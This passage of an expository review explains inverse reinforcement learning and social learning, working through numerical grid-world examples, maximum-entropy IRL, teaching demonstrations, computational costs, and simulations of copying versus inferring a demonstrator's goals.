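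Her first four steps are equally likely under both hypotheses, because both goals lie that way. At the corner, turning south is worth 10 − 2 = 8 if she wants the prize, and any other step is worth 6, because she would have to come back. If she wants the chair, going on east is worth 8 and turning south is worth 6. At an inverse temperature of 1, the turn south is e², or 7.4, times as likely if she wants the prize. Her last step south multiplies the odds that she wants the prize by the same factor, bringing them to e⁴, about 55 to 1. The learner had to work out the best route under each hypothesis to score these two steps, which is why IRL normally takes more computation than copying.

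If someone removes the wall, a learner that has inferred the goal and knows the new layout can compare the direct path, worth 10 − 2 = 8, with the old one, worth 10 − 6 = 4. It walks straight to the prize on its first attempt. A learner that copies the demonstrator's actions still goes north. A model-free learner that uses value shaping has raised its values for the six actions it saw, but these did not include stepping east from the start, so it will find the short path only if it happens to try it. The inferring learner has this advantage only if someone tells it that the wall is gone.

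### Doing as well as the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can match a demonstrator's performance without identifying the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is too close to the one in front. The learner does not know the weights, but it can observe how much of each feature the demonstrator's driving produces over time. Abbeel and Ng call these discounted totals feature expectations, written μ. The value of a policy is then

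value(π) = w₁ × μ₁(π) + w₂ × μ₂(π) + …

If two policies have the same totals, they have the same value for any weights. If the totals are close, so are the values, provided the weights are not too large. The learner can therefore aim to match the demonstrator's totals. It starts with any policy and looks for weights under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far. It then plans the best policy for those weights, adds it to its collection, and repeats the process until no weights give the demonstrator more than a small advantage.

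For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so no total can exceed 10. The demonstrator's totals are 8 for the middle lane and 1 for driving too close. The learner begins by driving at random and gets totals of 3 and 4. The differences are 5 and −3, so its first estimate of the reward favours the middle lane and penalizes driving too close. The best policy for this reward is to stay in the middle lane and never drive too close, which gives totals of 10 and 0. If the learner follows this policy on 72 per cent of trips and drives at random on the rest, its average totals are about 8.0 and 1.1, very close to the demonstrator's.

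This mixture meets Abbeel and Ng's standard, but the learner drives at random on more than a quarter of its trips. The careful policy would be better under any reward that favours the middle lane and penalizes driving too close. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could examine the policies in the collection and pick an acceptable one. They proved that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, at least one policy in the collection does about as well as the demonstrator under that reward. They point out that the weights the algorithm estimates along the way may differ from the demonstrator's.

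### Choosing among the behaviours that match

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that many policies and mixtures of policies can produce the same totals, and that Abbeel and Ng give no way to choose among them. Their own method selects the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's totals and is otherwise as even as possible. Entropy is a measure of this evenness. When actions have predictable results, the distribution is

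P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Σ exp(reward of path′), where the sum runs over all possible paths.

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. The learner adjusts the reward weights until the predicted totals match the observed ones. For example, if taxi drivers cover an average of 8 miles of interstate per trip and the current weights predict 5, it raises the weight on interstate miles. The method produces a single policy, so the learner doesn't need to switch between good and random driving.

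The formula resembles the Boltzmann model but applies to whole paths, not separate actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to work. Two share a road out of town and then divide, while the third has its own road from the start. The action-level model gives each road out of town a probability of 50 per cent, so the two routes that share a road get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. If drivers used the three routes equally, a learner with the action-level model at β = 1 would wrongly infer that the shared road is worth about 0.69 more than the other.

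Which model is better depends on how people choose routes, so Ziebart and colleagues compared them using GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route by 22 features, including types of road and turn. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest, given where each trip started and ended. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3 per cent for the action-level model and 72.4 per cent for a rule that always predicted the fastest route.

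The maximum-entropy model's lead over the action-level model was statistically significant but small. The test measured how well the models predicted routes, which is easier to check than whether they correctly inferred what the drivers cared about.

When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method uses an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later work developed maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as the most popular formulation at the time.

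### Inferring beliefs as well as desires

In the examples so far, the learner has assumed that the demonstrator understands the environment correctly. If that assumption may be false, the learner can infer beliefs and rewards together:

P(R, B | actions) = P(actions | R, B) × P(R, B) / P(actions)

B is the demonstrator's transition model. The learner now predicts what a person with reward R would do if they believed B, even if B is wrong.

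Suppose the wall has gone, but the demonstrator still starts by walking north. She may think the wall is still there. She may also know that it has gone but like the view from the northern passage. Let the view be worth 6 to her if she likes it and nothing otherwise, with the other rewards as before and an inverse temperature of 1. The probability that she goes north is then:

| | She thinks the wall is there | She knows the wall has gone |
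|---|---|---|
| She does not care about the view | 100% | 12% |
| She likes the view | 100% | 88% |

If all four combinations were equally likely at first, her step north raises the probability that she believes in the wall from 50 to 67 per cent, and the probability that she likes the view from 50 to 63 per cent. If the learner saw her look at the place where the wall used to be, it can rule out the left-hand column, and the probability that she likes the view rises to 88 per cent. Russell's requirement for information about the agent's senses is therefore useful in practice, because the same step is much better evidence of a desire once the learner knows what the demonstrator has seen.

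Psychologists call this approach inverse planning. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum that uses it to model how people infer others' beliefs and desires.

Possible beliefs are even harder to list than possible rewards, so researchers have to restrict which ones they consider. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that an agent understands the basic structure of its task but not the exact numbers that govern it. It applies its method to simulated agents in a neuroscience task where the player catches fireflies in virtual reality.

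### When the demonstrator is teaching

The methods above treat the demonstrator as someone who is simply doing a task. A person who knows a learner is watching may act differently. Ho and colleagues describe a cook who makes sure a beginner sees them wash their hands after touching raw chicken.

In their model, a teacher thinks about what an observer would infer from each possible demonstration, and favours the ones that would best reveal the true reward:

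P(demonstration | R) = P(R | demonstration)^α / Σ P(R | demonstration′)^α, where the sum runs over all the demonstrations the teacher could give.

P(R | demonstration) is the probability that an observer would assign to the reward R after seeing the demonstration, if the observer assumed that the demonstrator was just doing the task. The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. Suppose the goal is either a prize or a chair, and two equally short routes, one western and one eastern, lead to the prize. Someone who wants the prize takes each route half the time, while someone who wants the chair takes the western route 10 per cent of the time and the eastern route 30 per cent. If both goals are equally likely at first, an observer will be 83 per cent sure that the goal is the prize after seeing the western route, but only 63 per cent sure after seeing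 the eastern one. A teacher who wants to show that the prize is the goal, and can choose only between these two routes, takes the western one 57 per cent of the time if α = 1 and 95 per cent of the time if α = 10.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each. In one, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and half earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people who were teaching took the more revealing path on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

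The other experiment used coloured tiles. Some colours were safe, and people lost 2 points for stepping on the others. People who were just doing the task went efficiently to the goal. People who were teaching crossed a wider variety of safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them. On average, the teachers returned to an already visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task.

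These detours could easily mislead a learner that assumes the demonstrator is efficient. Someone who keeps circling an orange tile might appear to like orange, when they only mean that orange is safe. Yet when Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths. They had barred the algorithm from giving any coloured tile a positive reward, which may have protected it from this mistake. A learner that knew it was being taught could avoid the mistake by replacing the Boltzmann model in Bayes' rule with the teaching formula. Ho and colleagues leave the question of how much this would help to future research.

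*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function at the start. The game gives the human a reason to teach, because both players do better once the robot knows what to aim for.

### From an inferred reward to an action

Inferring what the demonstrator wants does not by itself change what the learner does. After the ten choices between A and B, the learner puts the odds that A rewards the demonstrator at 403 to 1, but it has not yet worked out what A is worth to itself. If it assumes that A and B would reward it as they reward the demonstrator, it expects a reward of 0.998 from A and 0.002 from B. At its own inverse temperature of 3, it then picks A 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent under value shaping after the same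 ten choices.

Here the learner used the average reward, weighted by probability. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this also works in longer tasks, where the policy that is best for the average reward loses the least on average, given the learner's uncertainty. The learner therefore has to plan only once more, however many rewards it still considers possible.

The learner can also plan with its own preferences. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) studies a variant of IRL in which the learner already knows what the demonstrator likes and infers what each option contains. Suppose one slot machine gives chocolate 70 per cent of the time and nuts 30 per cent, and another does the reverse. The learner does not know which is which, but it watches a demonstrator who values chocolate at 1 and nuts at 0 choose the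 left machine eight times and the right machine twice. With β = 1, the odds are 11 to 1 that the left machine gives more chocolate. A learner who prefers nuts should therefore choose the right machine, even though the demonstrator mostly avoided it.

A learner can also use an inferred reward to decide whom to copy. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), people watched two simulated agents, one of which shared their preferences, collect coloured gems. When participants later could not see where the gems were, 63 of 72 followed the agent that shared their preferences. Because that agent already knew the way, they did not have to plan their own route to a gem.

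A learner that has inferred a goal still has to find a way to reach it when there is no one to follow. Once the wall is gone, knowing that the demonstrator wanted the prize lets the learner reach it in two steps only if the learner can plan with the new layout. Otherwise, it can use the inferred reward in trial-and-error learning, counting each arrival at the prize as worth 10, but it then has to find the short path by experience, as the model-free copier does.

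## What does each method need, and how much computation does it take?

To infer a reward, a learner needs information that a copier can do without.

| Does the method need… | Decision biasing | Value shaping | Social generalization | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible actions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible outcomes? | No | No, though one version uses them | Yes | No, beyond the states the demonstrator passes through |
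| The learner's own reward feedback? | Only for lasting learning | Only to correct mistakes | Not at first, but it is more reliable than others' results | No |
| A transition model? | Only in one version | No | No | Yes, or a chance to practise |
| A set of candidate rewards? | No | No | No | Yes |
| A theory of how the demonstrator chooses? | No | No | No | Yes |

Social generalization also needs a measure of how similar the options are. IRL has the most requirements, but it can recover a reward that the learner has never received.

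### Counting operations in a small grid

The following count is an illustration, not a measurement. It uses the maze that Keßler and colleagues simulated, a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent can try to move up, down, left or right. Four squares have rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75. A visit ends when the agent reaches a positive reward, or after 40 actions. The learner watches a demonstrator make ten visits.

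Value shaping adds one bonus for each action the learner sees, so it takes at most 10 × 40 = 400 additions. The simplest version of decision biasing only mixes four pairs of probabilities each time the learner moves.

Planning takes more computation. The grid has 100 squares and 4 actions, so there are 400 action values. In each sweep, a planner updates all 400, using the values of the square each action leads to. A sweep spreads the effect of a reward back by only about one square, so the planner needs many sweeps. Fifty sweeps take 20,000 updates.

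Brute-force IRL repeats this calculation for every candidate reward. If the learner knows the four rewards and the four places but not which goes where, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 candidates, which take 480,000 updates in total. If the three positive rewards could be anywhere on the grid, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 candidates, which take about 19.4 billion updates.

A computer that makes a billion updates a second would finish the larger job in under 20 seconds, but a fourth prize would increase the time to about half an hour, and a fifth to about two days.

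More demonstrations require little extra computation. Once the learner has solved the grid for every candidate, it can score another visit by looking up at most 40 values per candidate, and it can reuse the solutions for other demonstrators in the same grid. It must store 9,600 numbers for 24 candidates and 388 million for 970,200 to keep these solutions.

The count also assumes that the learner knows the layout. Without a map, it would have to try each of the 400 combinations of square and action at least once, except those it could learn by watching. If its moves sometimes failed, it would need more tries.

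Copying methods do not always take less computation than inference. In social generalization, for example, the number of operations in an exact Gaussian process calculation grows with the cube of the number of results. Ten results need about a thousand operations, but 400 need about 64 million, far more than IRL with 24 candidates.

### When goal inference is provably hard

The growth with each added prize is an example of a more general problem. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, analysed the complexity of Bayesian inverse planning, in which an observer looks for the most probable goals behind a series of actions. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarize the result, which is that the problem is NP-hard in general. This means that nobody knows a method that solves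 every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

"Reasonable" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows, for example, with the square of the problem's size. Zeppi and Blokpoel compare this with exponential time, where the number of steps doubles whenever the size increases by one. In their example, a problem of size 20 takes 4 milliseconds with quadratic growth and 10.5 seconds with doubling. At size 50, the times are 25 milliseconds and about 357 years.

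In this version of goal inference, a person may pursue several goals at once, and each goal has several possible values. In the grid, each prize would be a goal and its possible locations would be the values. Ten goals have 1,024 combinations if each has two values, and ten billion if each has ten. The problem is tractable if both the number of goals and the number of values per goal are small.

Limiting the number of observed actions is not known to help. The observer has less behaviour to process, but still has just as many combinations of goals to consider.

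Zeppi and Blokpoel use these results to examine the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's proposal that imitation, teaching and social norms make people easier to interpret by making them more alike. They find that only some kinds of likeness would help. Rituals that shorten behaviour would not be enough, and shared intentions would not be either, because people can share a very large set of them. Habits that lead people to pursue few goals at a time could help, but only if each goal also had few possible values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel could not identify a social mechanism that would keep the number of values small.

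They also warn that accepting a roughly correct answer does not necessarily make an intractable problem tractable. The proof is therefore a real problem for the theory that people carry out Bayesian inverse planning in unrestricted situations, but it does not show that inference is hard in everyday cases. Inference is easy for an observer who already knows that a person wants one of 24 things, and most experiments on goal inference give people a short list like this. How people arrive at a short list outside the laboratory is a separate question.

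Some forms of IRL also require less. When the learner knows the states and the transition model, Ng and Russell's linear-programming method avoids the difficulty of finding the most probable combination of goals, because it only has to find one reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Searching without listing every reward

Most IRL algorithms avoid enumeration. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk moves between similar rewards. Ziebart and colleagues' method adjusts reward weights along the gradient, the direction that improves the match with the demonstrator. If the learner gave each grid square its own weight and needed 200 adjustments, it would make 200 × 20,000 = 4 million updates instead of 19.4 billion.

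A gradient method needs a reward that changes smoothly with its weights. If the reward is a neural network, the search may stop at weights that are better than any nearby but not the best overall.

After each adjustment, the learner must still work out how it would behave under the new reward. Researchers call this the inner loop, and the adjustment of the reward the outer loop. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the outer loop. A change in the reward affects the match only by changing the learner's best policy, so the gradient depends on how that policy would shift. The exact calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the policy, so a policy with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries.

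Sevriukov and colleagues show that, once the learner has found the best policy for the current reward, this matrix is proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's choices are to its parameters. They then approximate the calculation with a compressed sketch of the Fisher matrix, which takes less storage. The learner must still solve the inner loop, because the result depends on having the best policy.

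### Practising where the demonstrator has been

The inner loop can require far more computation when the learner has no transition model and must practise. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard IRL can require on the order of |A|^T interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps. With 4 actions and 40 steps, this is about 10²⁴ interactions.

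This is a worst case, which can arise in an environment like a branching tree, where every sequence of actions leads somewhere different and only one path earns a reward. The 10 by 10 grid is much easier because many paths lead to the same square.

A demonstration shows the learner which states are worth reaching. Swamy and colleagues therefore let it start practising from states the demonstrator visited. One of their algorithms works backwards:

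1. Put the learner where the demonstrator was just before the last step, and let it learn what to do there.
2. Put it where the demonstrator was one step earlier. Let it try different actions, and have it finish with what it has already learned.
3. Continue back to the start.

The number of interactions at each stage now grows in proportion to T³ × |A|², multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy required and the range of policies and rewards considered. With T = 40 steps and |A| = 4 actions, T³ × |A|² is about a million.

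The learner is faster but less reliable. An early mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it has had no practice. In the worst case, its shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps, whereas in standard IRL it grows only in proportion to them. With an average error of 0.001 and 40 steps, the shortfall could reach 1.6, compared with 0.04 for standard IRL.

Swamy and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two kinds of practice. With 25 demonstrations per learner, the mixed method found good policies faster than a strong standard method on four of five simulated control tasks. Starting from the demonstrator's states half the time worked better than always starting there in the walking tasks, but worse in the two maze tasks, where exploration is harder.

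The method assumes someone can put the learner into any state the demonstrator visited. Most simulators allow this, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is impractical when a robot is hard to reset. The paper argues instead for giving low values to actions that lead the learner away from the demonstrator's states, so that it does not waste time exploring elsewhere.

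*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids resets by adding the demonstrator's recorded steps to the learner's memory, as if they were its own experience. It also uses the demonstrator's next action to estimate how much a state is worth. These changes sped up learning on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, but according to the paper, a stronger theoretical explanation of why they work is still needed.

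### Removing the inner loop

A learner can sometimes read differences in value directly from a demonstrator's choices. Under the softmax rule,

ln π(A) − ln π(B) = β × [Q(A) − Q(B)]

If a demonstrator picks A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, the log probabilities of the two choices differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 1, the learner can therefore work out without planning that A is worth 1.39 more than B to this demonstrator.

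Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They first train a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to turn random noise into actions like the demonstrator's. The direction in which the model adjusts an action shows how the action's value rises and falls nearby. A second network learns the action values from these slopes.

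The learner cannot tell from the slopes whether all the actions in a state are worth a lot or a little, because adding the same amount to each action's value does not change the demonstrator's choices. It needs to know this because it calculates the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action. Chen and colleagues choose the amounts to add that keep the implied rewards small, and set the value of finished states to 0. Other choices would give different rewards, but the differences would take the form of Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based rewards, so they would not change which policy is best in that environment.

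The method assumes that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, and it needs many demonstrations and a separate set of recorded transitions. Its results worsened when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues had earlier raised a more general objection to inferring rewards from action values. These values depend on the environment as well as the reward, so the learner has to learn about the environment and then remove that information. If the demonstrations come from different environments, the inferred rewards may be inconsistent. This objection appears to apply to the 2026 method too.

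Chen and colleagues measured running times on six simulated tasks. They timed their method both with and without the training of its diffusion model, so the difference is the training time. The diffusion model reproduces the demonstrator's actions, so this is the time taken by a form of behaviour cloning, which trains a policy on recorded actions without inferring a reward.

| Task | Copying only (hours) | Copying, then inferring the reward | Fastest other IRL method | Slowest other IRL method |
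|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 9.76 |
| Medium maze | 0.30 | 1.07 | 2.65 | 13.80 |
| Large maze | 0.38 | 1.80 | 3.05 | 13.33 |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.35 | 1.87 | 3.33 | 18.42 |
| Pushing a block | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.57 | 9.50 |
| Turning a pen | 0.53 | 1.71 | 3.79 | 18.52 |

Copying and then inferring the reward took 2.3 to 5.3 times as long as copying alone, and the slowest IRL methods took 35 to 65 times as long. The developers of the fastest IRL method measured these times, which depend on how each program was set up. Their method produces a reward rather than a policy, so a learner still has to solve the task once before it can act.

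### What nobody has measured

The evidence on how much computation these methods take in people is much weaker. Keßler and colleagues describe mentalizing as computationally demanding and often intractable, but their simulation measured rewards and what the learners knew, not computation. Najar and colleagues call value shaping computationally simpler than inference, but in their experiments the two models had the same number of adjustable parameters. The inference model also kept a second set of values, for the demonstrator, and used them to bias the learner's choices. With only two options, this probably added little computation.

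Inference may well take people more effort in larger tasks, but the proofs and running times don't establish this. The proof of NP-hardness applies to an exact calculation that people may not perform, and the running times are those of particular programs. Levy and colleagues' fishing game did not resolve the question either.

### Storing a model of each person

Inferring preferences can also take more memory, because a learner has to store a separate model of each person to reuse the preferences it infers. Plain decision biasing needs only the demonstrator's latest choice, and value shaping stores its effects in values the learner already keeps.

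Taylor-Davies and Lucas (2023), in *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation*, study this trade-off in simulations where a learner must choose whom to copy. The learner does best with a demonstrator whose preferences resemble its own, so it benefits from remembering what each demonstrator likes. Taylor-Davies and Lucas score a set of memories χ by

(1 − λ) × U(χ) − λ × C(χ)

where U is the reward the learner can earn by using the memories, C is their cost, and λ sets how much the cost matters. They measure cost as entropy, here the amount of information the memories contain.

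Suppose the learner stores how much each of 100 people likes each of 100 squares. That makes 10,000 values. If neighbouring squares have similar values, some of this information is redundant, and the learner could save space by storing one value for each block of squares. It could also sort people into five groups, which takes 500 values for the groups' average preferences and a label of about 2.3 bits for each person.

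In the simulations, individual models were at least as good as group models when the penalty for using memory was low, and group models were at least as good when it was high. In between, the better choice depended on how much people within a group differed. Taylor-Davies and Lucas chose entropy as a simple stand-in for the resources needed to acquire and store a model, so the simulations do not measure how much memory people use to model others.

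### The hidden costs of copying

A value-shaping learner does much more than the 400 additions in the grid. In Keßler and colleagues' simulation, the copiers made ten visits of their own while the demonstrator was present, which could mean another 400 steps. The learner lost a point for each step that didn't reach a positive reward, and it updated its values after every step. Learners with a transition model also made updates from imagined steps, and one version of decision biasing had to plan a route to the demonstrator.

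Someone also has to decide how strongly the learner should copy. Keßler and colleagues used a search program to find the settings that earned the most reward across 1,000 simulated mazes. Testing a single setting on ten visits to each maze can take 400,000 steps, nearly as many as the 480,000 updates that brute-force IRL needs for 24 candidates.

When Keßler and colleagues tuned the learning rates together with the strength of copying, the search kept producing low learning rates. Learners with these rates did well while they had a demonstrator to follow, but they learned little for themselves and did badly once the demonstrator left. The researchers therefore fixed the learning rates at values that worked well for learners without a demonstrator.

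A designer may need to do this tuning only once for a whole class of tasks, and evolution or earlier experience might do it for an animal or a person. IRL also has settings to tune, including the inverse temperature assumed for the demonstrator. Najar and colleagues' agreement rule removes some of the tuning a copier needs and adds only one comparison and one small update per demonstration, but it relies on preferences the learner has formed by its own trial and error.

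## Can copying pass on knowledge of the environment as well as behaviour?

In Wu, Vélez and Cushman's scheme, a learner acquires a demonstrator's knowledge of the world by inferring the demonstrator's beliefs. Keßler and colleagues used simulations to explore a simpler method. Their learners only follow the demonstrator or assign higher values to its actions. This changes where the learners go, and they learn about the environment from what they find there.

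### The maze and the six learners

The 10-by-10 grid consists of four 5-by-5 blocks, each with its own walls and one place for a reward. The researchers shuffled and rotated the blocks for each simulation, which gives 4! × 4⁴ = 6,144 possible layouts. They randomly assigned the four rewards, ranging from 0 to 75, to the four places. The learner starts each episode on one of the four central squares. It loses one point for every unrewarded step, including any step into a wall, which leaves it where it is. The rewards vary from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 10.

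Keßler and colleagues ran three experiments of 1,000 simulations each. Each learner has 20 episodes in a maze. For the first ten it can watch a demonstrator, a model-based learner that has already spent 120 episodes in the same maze, and for the last ten it is alone. The experiments differ only in the last ten episodes. In the first experiment, nothing else changes when the demonstrator leaves. In the second, two of the four rewards swap places, and in the third, the starting squares move one step towards the corners.

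The study has six learners because it combines two kinds of individual learning, model-free and model-based, with three ways of treating the demonstrator. A learner can ignore the demonstrator, use decision biasing or use value shaping.

### Learning from imagined steps

The model-based learners use Dyna-Q, a method that Richard Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna-Q learner updates its values after each real step, as a model-free learner does, and also updates its transition model. It then practises in its head:

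1. Pick at random a state it has already visited and an action it has already taken there.
2. Use the learned model to predict the reward and the next state.
3. Update the value of that action as if the step had just happened.
4. Repeat. The number of repetitions varies randomly around an average, which the researchers tuned.

Suppose a corridor runs through squares 1, 2 and 3 to a prize of 50. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and steps carry no penalty. On its first trip, a model-free learner raises only the value of the last step, to 25, because all values were still 0 when it took the earlier steps. On the second trip, it raises the value of moving from square 2 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 25 = 11.25. The value of moving from square 1 doesn't change until the third trip.

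A Dyna-Q learner can do all this after one trip. If it simulates moving from square 2 and then from square 1, it raises those values to 11.25 and 5.06 before it walks the corridor again. It wastes some simulated steps because it picks them at random. It also simulates only steps it has taken before, so how much the simulation helps depends on where it has been.

### Following and shaping in a maze

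In a maze, Keßler and colleagues bias the learner towards whichever action brings it closest to the demonstrator's last observed position. Biasing it towards the demonstrator's latest action would make little sense, because the two are usually on different squares, where the same action has different results. If the demonstrator finishes first, its final square remains the target, so the learner heads for the place where the demonstrator found its reward.

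The model-free biaser has no map and measures distance as if there were no walls. When a wall separates it from the demonstrator, the social part of its policy can send it into the wall, and it gets around the wall only when the rest of its policy happens to take it another way. The model-based biaser uses its transition model to calculate the expected number of moves to the demonstrator.

A shaper can learn from a demonstrator without following it. It can add its bonus for an action it sees from the other side of the maze, which makes it more likely to take the same action when it later reaches that square. After the demonstrator finishes, the shaper learns alone for the rest of the episode.

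### What happened when the demonstrator left

| Learner | With the demonstrator | Alone, nothing else changed | Alone, two rewards swapped | Alone, starting squares moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no copying | Lowest reward | Below the model-based lone learner | No initial drop | Little effect |
| Model-based, no copying | Below all four copiers | Below the model-based copiers | Dropped, then recovered | Little effect |
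| Model-free biaser | Above both lone learners | Collapsed to the lowest reward | Largest drop | Collapsed |
| Model-based biaser | Above both lone learners | Kept improving and overtook the shapers | Dropped, then recovered | No initial dip |
| Model-free shaper | Matched the demonstrator | Stayed level | Dropped at first | Small dip, then recovered |
| Model-based shaper | Matched the demonstrator | Stayed level | Dropped, then recovered | Small dip, then recovered |

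Keßler and colleagues attribute the model-free biaser's collapse to over-reliance on the demonstrator, which left it with poor values for everything off the demonstrator's path. A model-free learner may also have poor values on the path. Suppose it follows the demonstrator along the same six steps to a prize of 50 in all ten episodes, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no discounting or step costs. The value of the last step reaches 45, but the value of the first step is only 0.3. This does not matter while the demonstrator is present, but once it leaves, the learner has almost nothing to guide its first move.

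The model-free shaper avoids this problem because it adds the bonus to every step of the demonstrator's path, including the first. The model-free lone learner does better than the biaser because it has had to find its own way from the start.

The tuning may also have contributed to the collapse. Keßler and colleagues tuned the copiers on only the ten episodes with the demonstrator, but tuned the lone learners on all 20. A biaser's performance without the demonstrator therefore had no effect on its tuning. A biaser tuned on all 20 episodes might have followed the demonstrator less closely and kept more of its performance when alone.

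The model-based biaser also sees mostly the demonstrator's part of the maze, but its imagined steps spread the value of a prize back to the starting squares. While the demonstrator is present, the bias sometimes pulls it away from an action its own experience favours. Without the bias, it can act on everything it has learned. Keßler and colleagues attribute its late lead to more effective replanning. Another possible reason, which they did not test, is that the biaser's values come entirely from rewards it has received, while the shapers start the second half with bonuses their own experience has only partly corrected.

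### How the learners came to resemble the demonstrator

At the end of each simulation, Keßler and colleagues compared the learner's values with the demonstrator's. They used a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of values rank actions, and calculated it separately for squares at different distances from a reward. A lone learner's values will also somewhat resemble the demonstrator's, because both are in the same maze. All the copiers except the model-free biaser had values closer to the demonstrator's than the lone learners did, and the resemblance was strongest near the rewards.

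They also compared the transition models of the model-based learners. The biaser and the shaper were about equally successful, and their models were both closer to the demonstrator's than the lone learner's was. The effect was again strongest near the rewards.

The second result is more surprising because neither copying rule directly changes the learner's transition model, which the learner updates only after its own moves. But a copier spends more of its limited time where the demonstrator goes than a lone learner does, so it learns more about which actions work in those squares.

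Keßler and colleagues call this belief transfer, but it differs from learning what the demonstrator believes. Suppose the demonstrator wrongly thinks a passage is blocked and always takes a longer route. A follower would learn the longer route correctly but would not come to believe that the passage is blocked, because it would have no experience of the passage. A learner that inferred beliefs from the detour could work out that the demonstrator thought the passage was blocked, and might adopt the same mistake.

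In the simulations, the demonstrator had practised for 120 episodes, so its beliefs about the squares it used were probably accurate. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a learner that has come to think like the demonstrator from one that simply has accurate beliefs about the same squares. A simulation in which the demonstrator held a false belief would distinguish them.

### When the rewards or the starting squares change

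After two rewards swapped places, all the learners except the model-free lone learner did worse at first. The shapers had an extra difficulty because they had raised their values for actions that might now lead to a poor reward. The model-based learners all recovered. They received no warning of the swap, so the experiment tested how quickly they relearned rather than whether they could plan for a change they knew about.

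The swap was also milder than it sounds, because it left the best reward, the 75, in place in half of the simulations on average. Four rewards make six possible pairs, and three of these do not include the 75.

To see what the learners knew at the end, Keßler and colleagues compared each learner's values with the best possible values for the new arrangement, including only states the learner had visited. All the copiers except the model-free biaser were more accurate than the lone learners.

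Most learners were less accurate two steps from a reward than one step away. Two equally good paths to one of the rewards split at about that distance, and a learner that always took one path did not update its values for the other. The model-free biaser and the model-free lone learner did not show this dip, because they explored more around the rewards, but they also settled more often for one of the smaller rewards.

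Moving the starting squares affected the model-free biaser more than the other learners. Both model-based copiers still clearly outperformed the model-based lone learner. The copiers' transition models resembled the demonstrator's about as much as in the first experiment, whereas the lone learner's resemblance changed more. Keßler and colleagues take this as a sign that the copiers had acquired more general knowledge of the maze. This is a modest test of generality, because a learner that starts one square further out can often rejoin a familiar path within a move or two.

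### How copying changes experience

Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, had already proposed the mechanism that these simulations explore. On their account, imitation makes some actions more frequent in the learner's experience, and the learner then learns about the world from that experience as it ordinarily would. They suggest that in people this involves hippocampal replay, in which a brain region important for memory reactivates past experiences. The imagined steps of Dyna-Q are a simple counterpart to this replay.

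The proposal would explain how someone can gain insight from an action they first copied without understanding it. For example, a person baking bread who pours water into a hot skillet because a friend does so will see the steam and the crust, and can later connect the two. They learn something about bread without considering what the friend believes.

Uchiyama and colleagues also use the idea to explain why humans imitate faithfully while chimpanzees tend to emulate. If humans are better at extracting causal knowledge from what they copy, copying benefits them more. The simulations fit this suggestion in one respect, because after the demonstrator left, biasing worked well only for the learner with a transition model.

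The comparison with apes is still speculative because, as Keßler and colleagues note, there is little research on model-based learning in non-human primates. Their biaser tracks where the demonstrator is but does not reproduce its movements, so it is a poor match for a child who copies every detail of a procedure.

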